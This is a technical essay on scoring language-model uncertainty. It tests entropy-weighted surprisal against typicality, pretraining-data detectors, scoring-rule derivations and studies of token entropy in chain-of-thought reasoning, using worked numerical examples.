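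*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) is less favorable to typical sampling. It tested GPT-2 models on prompts that ended in a repeated phrase. The large model kept repeating in 56% of continuations with typical sampling and 47% with nucleus sampling, though the paper suggests that a stricter threshold explains the difference. The paper also objects that typical sampling can exclude the most probable word. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.20 and eighty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 4.01 nats, which is closer to the surprisal of the rare tokens (4.61) than to that of the common one (1.61). With $\tau = 0.2$, typical sampling keeps twenty of the rare tokens and drops the common one.

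Meister and colleagues' raters judged fluency, relevance, coherence and interest, but not truth, so these experiments don't provide direct evidence about wrong answers.

### From typicality to weights

One could use local typicality to argue for entropy weighting. Entropy is expected surprisal. In locally typical text, actual surprisal is close to expected surprisal, so tokens at low-entropy positions carry little information. They would therefore reveal little about whether the answer is right, so the score should count them less.

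Entropy is expected surprisal by definition, but whether actual surprisal stays close to it depends on how the text was produced. Meister and colleagues report that text from several popular decoding methods, unlike human text, has surprisal well below entropy. Under greedy decoding, surprisal never exceeds entropy, so a low-entropy token must have low surprisal even without local typicality. But a high-entropy token can also have low surprisal. If the top token has a probability of 0.60 and forty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15 nats and the surprisal of the greedy choice is 0.51 nats.

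If the text is perfectly typical, $s_t = H_t$ at every token, so a low-entropy token already adds little to the sum of surprisals. Multiplying by entropy gives $H_t s_t = H_t^2$, which counts entropy twice, so a token with a tenth of the entropy contributes a hundredth as much. Squaring might still help to find errors, but typicality is no reason to prefer it to the first power. Predictable tokens dilute a plain average because they increase the token count in the denominator while adding little surprisal.

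Uniform information density supports the weighting even less, because the weighting has an effect only to the extent that text departs from uniformity. If information were spread perfectly evenly over locally typical text, every position would have the same entropy, all the weights would be $1/T$, and entropy weighting would be the plain average.

Typicality also fails to single out any particular set of weights. When a model samples a token, the difference $s_t - H_t$ is zero on average. It's still zero on average after multiplication by any weight that was fixed before the draw. Mudireddy and colleagues' result therefore extends to weighted averages, as long as the weights are bounded and their average doesn't shrink to zero:

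$$\frac{\sum_t w_t s_t}{\sum_t w_t} - \frac{\sum_t w_t H_t}{\sum_t w_t} \to 0.$$

This holds for weights that rise with entropy, fall with entropy or ignore it.

The most serious weakness is the move from information about the next token to information about whether the answer is right. There is something to be said for this move. Let $C$ record whether the finished answer is right, and let $Y_t$ be the next token. The mutual information $I(Y_t; C)$ is the average amount by which learning the token reduces uncertainty about $C$. Given the text so far, and using the model's own probabilities for the token,

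$$I(Y_t; C) \le H_t.$$

On average, then, the choice of token at a low-entropy position can't reveal much about correctness. This is probably the best theoretical reason to discount such tokens, and it doesn't involve typicality.

However, the inequality sets only an upper limit. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats, whether they are four ways to open the same sentence or four cities of which only one is correct, so entropy weighting treats the two positions alike. The choice of opening gives no information about whether the answer is right, while the choice of city determines whether it is right and so gives 0.56 nats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the highest entropies, such as those after an opening "The", come from plentiful evidence that many continuations are possible. High entropy of this kind reflects what the model knows about the language and doesn't mean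 that it is ignorant of the facts.

The limit can also mislead at low entropy. Suppose a model gives a wrong city a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01. The token it picks reveals at most 0.056 nats about correctness, because the answer was already almost certain to be wrong. A score meant to catch wrong answers should be high there, but an entropy weight gives that position almost no influence on the score.

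### An unlikely token at a predictable position

The difference between weighting by entropy and measuring typicality is easiest to see in single tokens. The table uses made-up distributions, and its last column gives each token's contribution to the numerator of an entropy-weighted surprisal score.

| Token produced | $H$ | $s$ | $s - H$ | $H \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.99, one alternative at 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.046 | 0.001 |
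| Probability 0.01, one alternative at 0.99 | 0.056 | 4.605 | 4.549 | 0.258 |
| One of four equal options | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.922 |
| Probability 0.60, forty alternatives at 0.01 each | 2.149 | 0.511 | −1.638 | 1.098 |

Under entropy weighting, the anomalous token, which has a probability of 0.01, contributes less than a seventh as much as the four-way choice. A typicality measure would flag the anomalous token, because its surprisal is 4.5 nats above the expected value, but not the four-way choice, where surprisal equals the expected value.

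Such an anomaly can occur in sampled text but not in a model's greedy output. If an answer has 200 positions like this one, the chance of drawing the unlikely token at least once is 87%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would prevent it here, since the more likely token's probability alone exceeds the threshold.

The problem is greater when a model scores text it did not generate, such as a person's answer or another model's. Even a greedy answer is outside text for a second model that checks it. The second model may assign almost no probability to a word at a position where it strongly predicted a different one, and a check should detect that disagreement.

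Typicality isn't necessarily the better score for greedy answers. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025), which extends locally typical sampling, uses the distance $|s - H|$ and notes that a token can be atypical by being either too predictable or too surprising. A greedy token can only be too predictable. In the last row of the table, the greedy token is sixty times as probable as any other token but deviates by 1.64 nats, while in the four-way choice, where the options are equally probable, the deviation is zero. Using the distance as an uncertainty score would therefore rank these two positions the wrong way round.

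### Scores that subtract the entropy

Researchers have used the gap between surprisal and entropy most often to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data. The text in this task always comes from outside the model, so large positive gaps are possible.

Min-K%, an early method introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, without using entropy. It is based on the idea that an unseen text is likely to contain some tokens to which the model gives very low probability. Averaging the least likely 20% of tokens worked best in a small trial. The method's average AUROC for telling seen texts from unseen ones was 0.72, 7.4% better than perplexity.

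Min-K%++ adjusted each token for what the model expected at its position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), a later paper on the same task, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$z_t = \frac{\ln p_t(y_t) + H_t}{\sigma_t} = \frac{H_t - s_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of surprisal over the next-token distribution. A strongly negative value means that the token was far more surprising than the model expected. For the anomaly in the table, $\sigma_t$ is 0.457 and $z_t$ is −9.95. Its low entropy makes it stand out more, whereas entropy weighting makes it fade. For four equal options, both the gap and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula needs a convention.

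Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, went further and discarded high-entropy tokens. Their method keeps a token only if the entropy is below a cut-off and the token's probability is among the lowest in the text, a combination they call "certain but wrong". It then averages the log-probabilities of these tokens, which Zhang and Wu expect to be less extreme in text the model was trained on. They argue that a low probability at a high-entropy position "doesn't signify much", because the model spread its probability over many tokens. They report improvements of up to 29.5% over earlier methods.

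This is nearly the reverse of entropy weighting. *PDR* (2026) argues instead that the early, high-entropy part of a text is the most revealing. If the model gives the actual token a high probability where many continuations would normally be plausible, it has probably memorised the passage. Later tokens are easy to predict from context whether or not the model has seen the text. Zhang and Wu, who look for surprising tokens where entropy is low, also rely on the relation between surprisal and entropy.

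These detectors have since lost some of their shine. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports the following scores for the largest of five models, where 50 is about chance:

| Source of text | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| GitHub | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| PubMed Central | 54.6 | 55.1 |

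Adjusting for entropy helped a little on three sources and hurt a little on GitHub. A successor, *Gap-K%* (2026), instead measures the gap between each token and the model's top prediction. That gap would be zero at every token of a model's own greedy answer.

Even a perfect detector would only find familiar text, which could include a false claim that appeared many times in the training data. The gap still has uses elsewhere. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) bases a decoding rule on the locally typical set, for cases where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training.

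### What the score stops measuring

A separate theoretical objection to any unequal weighting is that the weighted sum of surprisals, unlike the plain sum, does not equal the negative log-probability of the whole answer.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a reason to care about that. They start from proper scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast against the outcome in such a way that the true probabilities get the best expected grade. The usual choice is the logarithmic score, and it leads to the entropy over all possible answers, which one can only estimate by sampling. They use the zero-one score instead, which charges nothing if the outcome is the forecast's most probable answer $y^*$ and 1 otherwise. If the model's own distribution supplies the outcomes, the expected charge is

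$$1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

The summed surprisal of the most probable answer, $-\ln p(y^* \mid x)$, ranks prompts in the same order, so there is a derivation for using it as a measure of uncertainty. It is called the min-entropy of the answer distribution and never exceeds the distribution's Shannon entropy.

Greedy decoding only approximates $y^*$. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding picks A. But if the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the answer starting with B is more probable (0.36 versus 0.30). In simulations with 20 possible tokens and four-token answers, Aichberger and colleagues found that the greedy estimate was usually accurate.

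They also tested the greedy sum on six models and three sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five methods that sampled ten answers per question. The greedy sum came first in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

This derivation does not hold for entropy-weighted scores. One sign is that the scores no longer behave like probabilities, which Ielanskyi and colleagues note is already true of length normalisation. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each an even choice between two options. The four possible answers each have a probability of 0.25. Length normalisation turns each of these into 0.5, so they add up to 2 instead of 1. Entropy weighting gives the same result because the two tokens have equal entropy.

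The weighted score can also depend on how the tokenizer splits words. Suppose that four names are equally likely. If each name is a single token, the surprisal, entropy and weighted score are all 1.39 nats. If each name takes two tokens, with two equally likely options at each step, the surprisals still add up to 1.39 nats, but the weighted score falls to 0.69, even though the uncertainty about the name is unchanged. An unweighted average of the surprisals has the same defect, which summing them avoids.

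Weighting can even reverse the order of two answers. For example, one answer might have an even four-way choice followed by nine tokens at 0.99, each with one alternative, while another has ten even two-way choices. The first has a probability of 0.228 and the second about 0.001. The unweighted average surprisal is higher for the second answer, at 0.69 compared with 0.15 for the first. Entropy-weighted surprisal is 1.02 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so the first gets the higher uncertainty even though it is over 200 times as probable.

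Whether this reversal is a mistake depends on what the tokens mean. If the four-way choice was between cities and the ten even choices were between synonyms, the weighted score gives the better ranking. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for meaning. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning would require several samples, which would remove the measure's computational advantage.

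Their own results show how much wording can matter. With the same model judging correctness, the greedy sum had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73 across the six models when answers were short phrases, but 0.56 to 0.65 when they were full sentences. The derivation didn't protect the sum from this drop. Taking several samples didn't solve the problem either, since the sampling methods also got worse.

A defender of weighting can reply that an uncertainty score only needs to rank wrong answers above right ones, and that being a log-probability does not in itself improve a score's AUROC.

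The Calibrated Entropy Score, which combines the average and maximum token entropy, supports this reply. It isn't the log-probability of anything, yet Villani and colleagues report that it detected errors best among methods that need one pass and no access to a model's internals, across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models. They treat detection as a statistical test against entropies from correct answers, which gives them formal guarantees on error rates. Graded examples can thus give a score a statistical meaning even when it is no longer a probability, though the guarantees depend on new answers resembling the reference answers.

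## Are stop words the low-entropy tokens?

Entropy weighting assumes that stop words have low entropy and that low-entropy tokens are mostly stop words, rather than names, numbers or other words on which the answer depends. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true, and the evidence differs across ordinary prose, short factual answers and long written reasoning.

Entropy is measured at a position, not for a word, so "the entropy of prepositions" means the average entropy at positions where a preposition appeared. The same word can appear where entropy is very high, as when "the" opens an answer, or very low, as in "all over the world".

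### Ordinary prose

Few studies directly measure entropy by part of speech, and most of the support for the common assumption that stop words have low entropy is indirect. *Information from coincidences* (2026) measures how strongly a model's next-token predictions from several context windows agree. Agreement was highest at particles, prepositions, punctuation, conjunctions and pronouns, and lowest at content words. Auxiliary verbs such as "has" and "have" were the exception, with low agreement like that of content words. Agreement isn't the same as entropy, but high agreement should go with low entropy, because the predictions can agree strongly only if they all point to the same token. The exception matters because stop lists usually include auxiliaries.

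A model builds its prediction layer by layer, and researchers can read off a provisional top choice at each layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top choice at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to be the final one when the final token was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. This suggests function words are easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the model ends up certain of them, because a token can rank first from an early layer and still finish with a modest probability.

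The way models split words adds a complication. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, ran a small GPT-2 model over a corpus of English stories. The usual shortcut for a word's entropy is the entropy of its first token. They also sampled 512 whole words at each position and averaged their surprisals, which estimates the entropy of the full word. The relation between the two is

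$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{first token}) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\text{remaining tokens} \mid \text{first token})\bigr],$$

so the shortcut can only understate. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives span several tokens.

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "Aberdeen", "Abernethy", "Glasgow" or "Dundee", and the first two share the opening token "Aber". The entropy over whole words is 1.39 nats. The entropy over first tokens is 1.04 nats, and the remaining 0.35 is the average entropy of the rest of the word. After "Aber", the choice between the two endings has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the second token of "Glasgow", if the word is split in two, has zero entropy.

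Entropy weighting applies to individual tokens, so it gives long content words too little weight relative to prepositions. It also gives almost no weight to the later tokens of a name, which have low entropy but are not stop words.

### Short factual answers

Published measurements of entropy by word type in short factual answers are hard to find, so the closest evidence is the results for prose. They suggest that, except for the opening word, the premise that stop words have low entropy holds fairly well in a sentence such as "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", where grammar and the question leave few alternatives to "of" and "is".

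Even here, some content words also have low entropy. In the original worked example, "Scotland" had the same entropy as "of", because an answer tends to repeat the words of the question. The city's name would also have low entropy if the model were sure of it. When a model replies with only a name or date, there are no stop words to discount, so the weighting can only shift influence among the tokens in that name or date.

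### Forks in long reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of this reasoning from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B as it worked on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Of these tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672.

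They then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times and looked at the 100 highest and 100 lowest averages. The high group included many connectives, such as "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "given". They call these forking tokens because the reasoning can branch there. The low group was mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

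This casts doubt on both halves of the premise. Stop lists typically remove words like "because" and "since", but these are among the most uncertain tokens. The most certain tokens include pieces of mathematics, where a mistake would change the answer. However, these examples come from the two extremes, so they are little evidence about "of" and "the". Wang and colleagues note that most tokens outside the two groups combine the roles of linking and continuing.

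Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found the same imbalance on a larger scale. They sorted 45.9 million reasoning tokens from three models by entropy, and the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. They describe the biggest contributors as mainly transition words, such as "wait" and "but". But their picture of these tokens includes only complete English words, so it leaves out numbers, symbols and word fragments.

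The imbalance also limits what the weighting can achieve. If 60% of the tokens in every answer had zero entropy, dropping them would multiply every average by 2.5 and leave the answers in the same order. Removing near-certain tokens changes a ranking only when answers differ in their share of such tokens. Any other change must come from how the weighting treats the remaining 40%, where the question is which uncertain tokens matter.

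In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Park and Lei (2026) had two small models, Gemma-3-4b-it and Phi-4-mini-instruct, solve logic-grid puzzles. They compared the share of connectives among all tokens with the share among the most uncertain tokens.

| Model | Share of all tokens | Share of top 10% by entropy | Share of top 1% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.05% | 18.42% (4.55 times as common) | 23.37% (5.77 times) |
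| Phi | 6.73% | 18.58% (2.76 times) | 13.54% (2.01 times) |

Connectives are strongly overrepresented among the most uncertain tokens, but they still make up less than a quarter of Gemma's most uncertain 1%. For Phi, the overrepresentation weakens towards the extreme, among the tokens that would determine a maximum or top-few score.

Their connective list isn't a stop list. It leaves out "and" and "or", which mostly just join words, and it includes phrases such as "as a result". But it also contains "but", "if", "for", "before" and "because", which many stop lists share. Park and Lei also measured how often different kinds of token had an entropy above 1.0:

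| Kind of token | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | 40.9% | 56.8% |
| Negations | 12.3% | 34.5% |
| Quantifiers | 6.9% | 42.8% |
| Punctuation | 3.7% | 25.3% |
| Numbers | 1.0% | 20.6% |

Punctuation roughly fits the heuristic, at least for Gemma, but numbers do not. They had the lowest rate of any category for both models, and the order held at all four thresholds that Park and Lei tried. Some of those numbers probably only repeat a clue from the puzzle. Still, an entropy weight would tend to count a stray comma more than a wrong number, even though the number matters more to a reader checking the reasoning.

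High entropy also doesn't reliably identify the tokens that set the direction of the reasoning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) defined these planning tokens by their function. They extracted phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A typical phrase is "let's try a different approach". Most planning tokens were among the top 30% by entropy, but under 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation that didn't change the overall approach.

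The two findings are compatible because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 4% of a text and 60% of them had high entropy, they would account for 8% of the high-entropy group, twice their share of the whole text. The phrase list was also not meant to be exhaustive, so the true figure may be higher. Tokens that aren't part of a plan can also matter, since an uncertain step in a calculation can decide the answer.

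### Separating scaffold from content

Uncertainty at a forking position often has several parts, such as whether the model will write "Wait" or go straight to the result, which connective it will use, and what the result will be. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these parts exactly. They choose a set of scaffold tokens and call every other token content. The default scaffold set is 71 connectives and similar words, plus punctuation and formatting.

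Let $s$ be the total probability of the scaffold tokens at a position. Let $H^{S}$ be the entropy among the scaffold tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and let $H^{C}$ be the same for the content tokens. Then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C},$$

where $H_b(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content. This is the standard grouping rule for entropy, so it holds for any list of scaffold tokens.

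The table applies it to two made-up positions in a solution. The first is between two steps, where the model may insert any of six connectives or go straight to a result that is nearly certain. The second is in the middle of a calculation, where the model gives substantial probability to each of four numbers.

| | Between two steps | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold probability $s$ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
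| Scaffold options | six, equally likely | one |
| Content options | "12" (98%), "7" (2%) | four numbers, equally likely |
| Scaffold or content, $H_b(s)$ | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold token, $s\,H^{S}$ | 0.896 | 0 |
| Which content token, $(1-s)\,H^{C}$ | 0.049 | 1.359 |
| Total entropy $H$ | 1.638 | 1.457 |

The first position has the higher total entropy, so entropy weighting gives it more influence, although the model is nearly certain of the number. The content entropy $H^{C}$ is 0.098 at the first position and 1.386 at the second. Papamichalis and Ruane give a similar example, with content entropies of 0.08 and 1.34. Total entropy ranks the two positions in the opposite order, by a margin of 0.09 nats.

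They also state when such a reversal happens. Let $\delta$ be the difference in content entropy between two positions and $\gamma$ the difference in everything else, $H - H^{C}$. The two rankings conflict exactly when

$$\delta(\delta + \gamma) < 0.$$

In the example, $\delta$ is −1.260 and $\gamma$ is 1.353. The scaffold adds just enough entropy to outweigh the much lower uncertainty about content.

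To see how often this matters, they took the top 20% of tokens by entropy and counted the "scaffold-driven" positions, where the two scaffold terms together exceeded the content term. On reference solutions to school mathematics problems, 0–3% of these high-entropy tokens were scaffold-driven for older models (GPT-2 and the Pythia family), 19–24% for general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and 26–41% for versions trained on mathematics or on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

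Several of the Qwen models share a tokenizer and were given the same text, so they can be compared more directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model had 20.7%, a coding version 19.0%, a model with twice the parameters 22.4%, and an instruction-tuned version 24.3%. The mathematics version had 27.6%, and a version of that model trained on R1's outputs had 41.4%. The rise seems to come more from training on worked reasoning than from size, though the released models may differ in other ways too.

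Reading someone else's solution is not the usual setting for an uncertainty score, which normally judges text that the model wrote itself. Papamichalis and Ruane measured that for three of the models, and the differences between the groups largely disappear:

| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Reading reference solutions | Writing its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 24.3% | 32.9% |
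| Trained on R1's outputs | 41.4% | 34.6% |

So in all three, about a third of the positions that a top-20% rule would select owed most of their entropy to the scaffold. Content accounted for most of the entropy at the rest, but "content" here means any token not on the list, which includes words such as "the" and "is" when the default list is used.

Ranking tokens by $H^{C}$ would give the heuristic a new flaw, because $H^{C}$ ignores how likely the model is to write a content token. Suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred content words share the rest equally. The total entropy is only 0.10 nats, but $H^{C}$ is 4.61, so a position where the full stop is nearly certain would rank as a major fork. This may help explain why, when the base Qwen2.5 model wrote its own solutions, only 16.1% of the top 20% of tokens by total entropy were also in the top 20% by content entropy.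 Random selection would give about 20%. The scaffold-driven share avoids the problem by using $(1-s)H^{C}$, which is very small in the full-stop example.

### Counting function words as scaffold

The default list consists of connectives and formatting, so it tests the premise for only some of the tokens a stop list would include. Papamichalis and Ruane also tried a broader list that adds 81 articles, prepositions, auxiliaries, pronouns and conjunctions. This is their closest equivalent to a stop list, although it also keeps the original connectives and punctuation.

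For Pythia-410M, changing the definition raised the scaffold-driven share from 0.4% to 28.9%. The rate at which total and content entropy disagreed about a random pair of positions rose from 12.5% to 24.1%. Because the results can depend this much on the definition, the 0–3% figure for older models shouldn't be taken as evidence that their function words are predictable.

Two more of their measurements test the premise more directly. The first is the average probability the model gives to listed tokens, which roughly indicates how common they are. The second is the share of the top 20% of positions by entropy where the token in the text was on the list. If function words were the low-entropy tokens, the second number should be well below the first.

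| Model and text | Default list: average probability | Default list: share of top 20% | Broader list: average probability | Broader list: share of top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, reading | 18% | 13.4% | 38% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, writing | 26% | 22.8% | 40% | 45.4% |
| Trained on R1's outputs, writing | 28% | 31.8% | 48% | 63.8% |

Subtracting the default columns from the broader ones gives the figures for the added function words. In Pythia, these words accounted for about 20% of the probability and 16.5% of the high-entropy positions, so they were somewhat less uncertain than average. The corresponding figures were about 14% and 22.6% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, and about 20% and 32.0% for the model trained on R1's outputs. In these two models, which wrote their own reasoning, function words were around 1.6 times as common among the most uncertain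 tokens as their average probability would suggest.

This is nearly the opposite of what entropy weighting assumes. The estimate is rough, because average probability isn't a count of the words written, and sampling at a low temperature (0.6 here) can change how the two compare. The comparison also changes both the model and the task, from reading to writing. Still, connectives alone can't explain the result, because the default list already contains most of them.

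A likely reason is that models writing freely can open a sentence or clause with "the", "we", "this", "I" or "it", just as the Edinburgh answer could open with "The" or "It". Once a calculation is under way, there is little uncertainty about the symbols and numbers that follow. The function words then determine the phrasing, and the content follows from it.

The broader list also changes where the entropy seems to come from. The content term's share of average entropy fell from 62.2% to 31.3% for the model trained on R1's outputs, and from 68.5% to 41.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Under this definition, more than half the entropy in both models' reasoning comes from whether to write a function word or connective and which one to choose. The plain average includes this entropy, and weighting by total entropy cannot remove it.

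All of these results come from mathematics problems and models with at most 3 billion parameters. They could differ for larger models or for answers in everyday prose.

### When a connective decides the answer

The entropy of function words and connectives can still be useful. When a model splits its probability between "therefore" and "unless", its uncertainty may be between two conclusions. Stop lists treat such words as having no content, which can be a mistake in a chain of reasoning.

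Park and Lei tested this by replacing a single connective with a random one and letting the model continue. On the logic-grid puzzles, 41.1% of previously correct solutions ended in a wrong answer, and 16.2% of previously wrong solutions ended in a right one. On a second set of deduction problems, a random swap made 22.8% of correct solutions wrong when it replaced a connective and 13.0% when it replaced another uncertain token.

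Whether the connective's meaning did the damage is less clear. Replacing it with another of the same logical type, such as "however" for "but", derailed 21.7%, almost as many as a random replacement. Part of the effect may come from forcing the model to use wording it would not have produced. Park and Lei argue that meaning does matter, because replacing a causal connective such as "therefore" with one that introduces an example corrected 38.6% of the wrong solutions.

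Papamichalis and Ruane measured the link between scaffold tokens and the content that follows them, without looking at correctness. In the model trained on R1's outputs, the choice of scaffold token carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it (interval 0.76 to 0.85). The choice clearly affects what comes next, but some of that effect is bound to be grammatical, especially if the first content token can be "the" or "is". A different next word also need not lead to a different answer.

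Wang, Yu and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 entropy threshold. Lowering it only at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy on the competition problems much more than lowering it only at the other positions. Raising it worked better at high-entropy positions than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. High-entropy positions therefore affect whether the model reaches the right answer, at least taken together.

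A compression experiment by Papamichalis and Ruane seems to suggest the opposite. They kept half the tokens of each solution and asked the model for the answer from those tokens. With the highest-entropy tokens, the model trained on R1's outputs answered 19.9% of the school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 38.7% for tokens picked at random and 52.2% for tokens picked by content entropy. Much of that gap arose because some solutions stated the final answer before the end, and some selections happened to keep it. After the researchers deleted those statements, accuracy was 8.3% for tokens picked by raw surprisal, 12.0% for tokens picked by content surprisal and 12.4% for tokens picked at random. Before the deletion, the entropy and surprisal versions of each method had produced similar results.

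High-entropy tokens summarize a text poorly, but they may still be useful for detecting a model's uncertainty. For example, the word "however" can change the course of a solution, even though it means nothing without the text that follows.

An uncertainty score should reflect whether the branches end in answers of different quality, and entropy gives only an upper limit on this. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for training models on right and wrong answers, and its experiments suggest that the limit is still useful on average. Among correct solutions, training only on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy as training only on high-entropy tokens.

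For a single connective, the limit can be far higher than the information the word gives about correctness. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "So" or "Wait", and the answer is right 95% of the time after "So" and 65% after "Wait". The choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats but gives only 0.08 nats of information about correctness, about a ninth as much.

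## How else can uninformative tokens be discounted?

Entropy alone can't distinguish uncertainty about an answer from uncertainty about its wording. Other methods try to identify unimportant tokens using word lists, the effect of deleting a word, trained models of importance, or attention weights between tokens. Claim-conditioned probability instead compares the meanings of the words the model could have written, because even an important word can have high entropy when the likely alternatives mean the same thing.

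### Word lists, keywords and rarity

A stop list is the simplest filter. A program ignores each word on the list or treats it as certain. The lookup takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so "The" at the start of the Edinburgh answer loses its influence however uncertain it was. Dropping "The", "of", "is" and the full stop leaves "capital", "Scotland" and "Edinburgh". Entropy weighting over those three words gives "Edinburgh" 77% of the weight, compared with 35% over the whole sentence. A program can therefore use the list to remove function words and entropy to weight the rest. But each language needs its own list, and a list can't filter out "capital" and "Scotland" on the grounds that they only repeat the question.

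Focus, a method that Tianhang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a chosen set of words instead of removing one. A language-processing program picks out keywords by their part of speech and by whether they are names, and every other token scores zero. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

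$$u_t = \mathbf{1}[y_t \in \mathcal{K}]\,\Bigl(h_t + \gamma \sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\,u_j\Bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of keywords, $h_t$ is token $t$'s surprisal plus the exponential of its entropy, and $a_{tj}$ is the share of token $t$'s attention that goes to the earlier token $j$. The second term carries uncertainty forward, so a name that depends on an uncertain earlier name also scores as uncertain. Yeh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9.

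Focus also adjusts the probabilities for rarity before computing $h_t$. It multiplies each candidate's probability by its inverse document frequency, which is high for words found in few documents, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "He moved to" a model gives "the" 0.60, "Glasgow" 0.25 and "Dundee" 0.15, and the inverse document frequencies are 0.1 for "the" and 5 for each city. The adjusted probabilities are then 0.03, 0.61 and 0.36.

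In this example, the rarity adjustment makes the rare word "Glasgow" count for less, lowering its surprisal from 1.39 to 0.50 nats. The adjustment removes competition from common words, so the adjusted surprisal mostly reflects the choice between cities. That is useful if "the" was only the start of another phrasing, such as "the city of Glasgow". However, rarity has nothing to do with truth. If "Dundee" had a rarity value of 7, its adjusted probability would rise to 0.44 even though the model's own probabilities hadn't changed.

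Unlike a stop list, Focus needs a tagger for the language, document counts, and access to the model's attention weights. Yeh and colleagues used a million documents for the counts, and commercial interfaces usually don't provide attention weights.

### Deleting a word and measuring the change

Lists treat a word the same way in every sentence. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, instead measure how much each token matters to the answer in front of them. Their method, SAR, deletes one token and asks a separate model how similar the question and answer are before and after. If $g$ is that similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, the token's relevance is

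$$R_t = 1 - g\bigl(x \cup y,\; x \cup y \setminus y_t\bigr),$$

and the token-level score is a relevance-weighted average of surprisal:

$$S_R = \frac{\sum_t R_t\,s_t}{\sum_t R_t}.$$

Duan and colleagues call $s_t$ "token entropy", but it is the surprisal of the token produced, so their method does not use entropy in the sense meant here.

In their example, a model answers the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" with "density of an object". The token "of" is very uncertain, even though the answer is not. This is probably because the model could have stopped after "density". The table gives made-up numbers for such a case. At "of", the alternatives are ending the answer (0.30) and "is" (0.20). Every other token has a single alternative.

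| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy | Relevance | Share by entropy | Share by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| of | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.030 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.025 |
| an | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| object | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The plain average of surprisal is 0.204. Entropy weighting raises it to 0.483 by giving two-thirds of the weight to "of", whereas relevance weighting lowers it to 0.061. Only relevance weighting takes into account which word is uncertain. If "density" and "of" swapped distributions, so that the model was uncertain about the answer itself, the relevance-weighted score would rise to 0.526 and the other two scores would stay the same.

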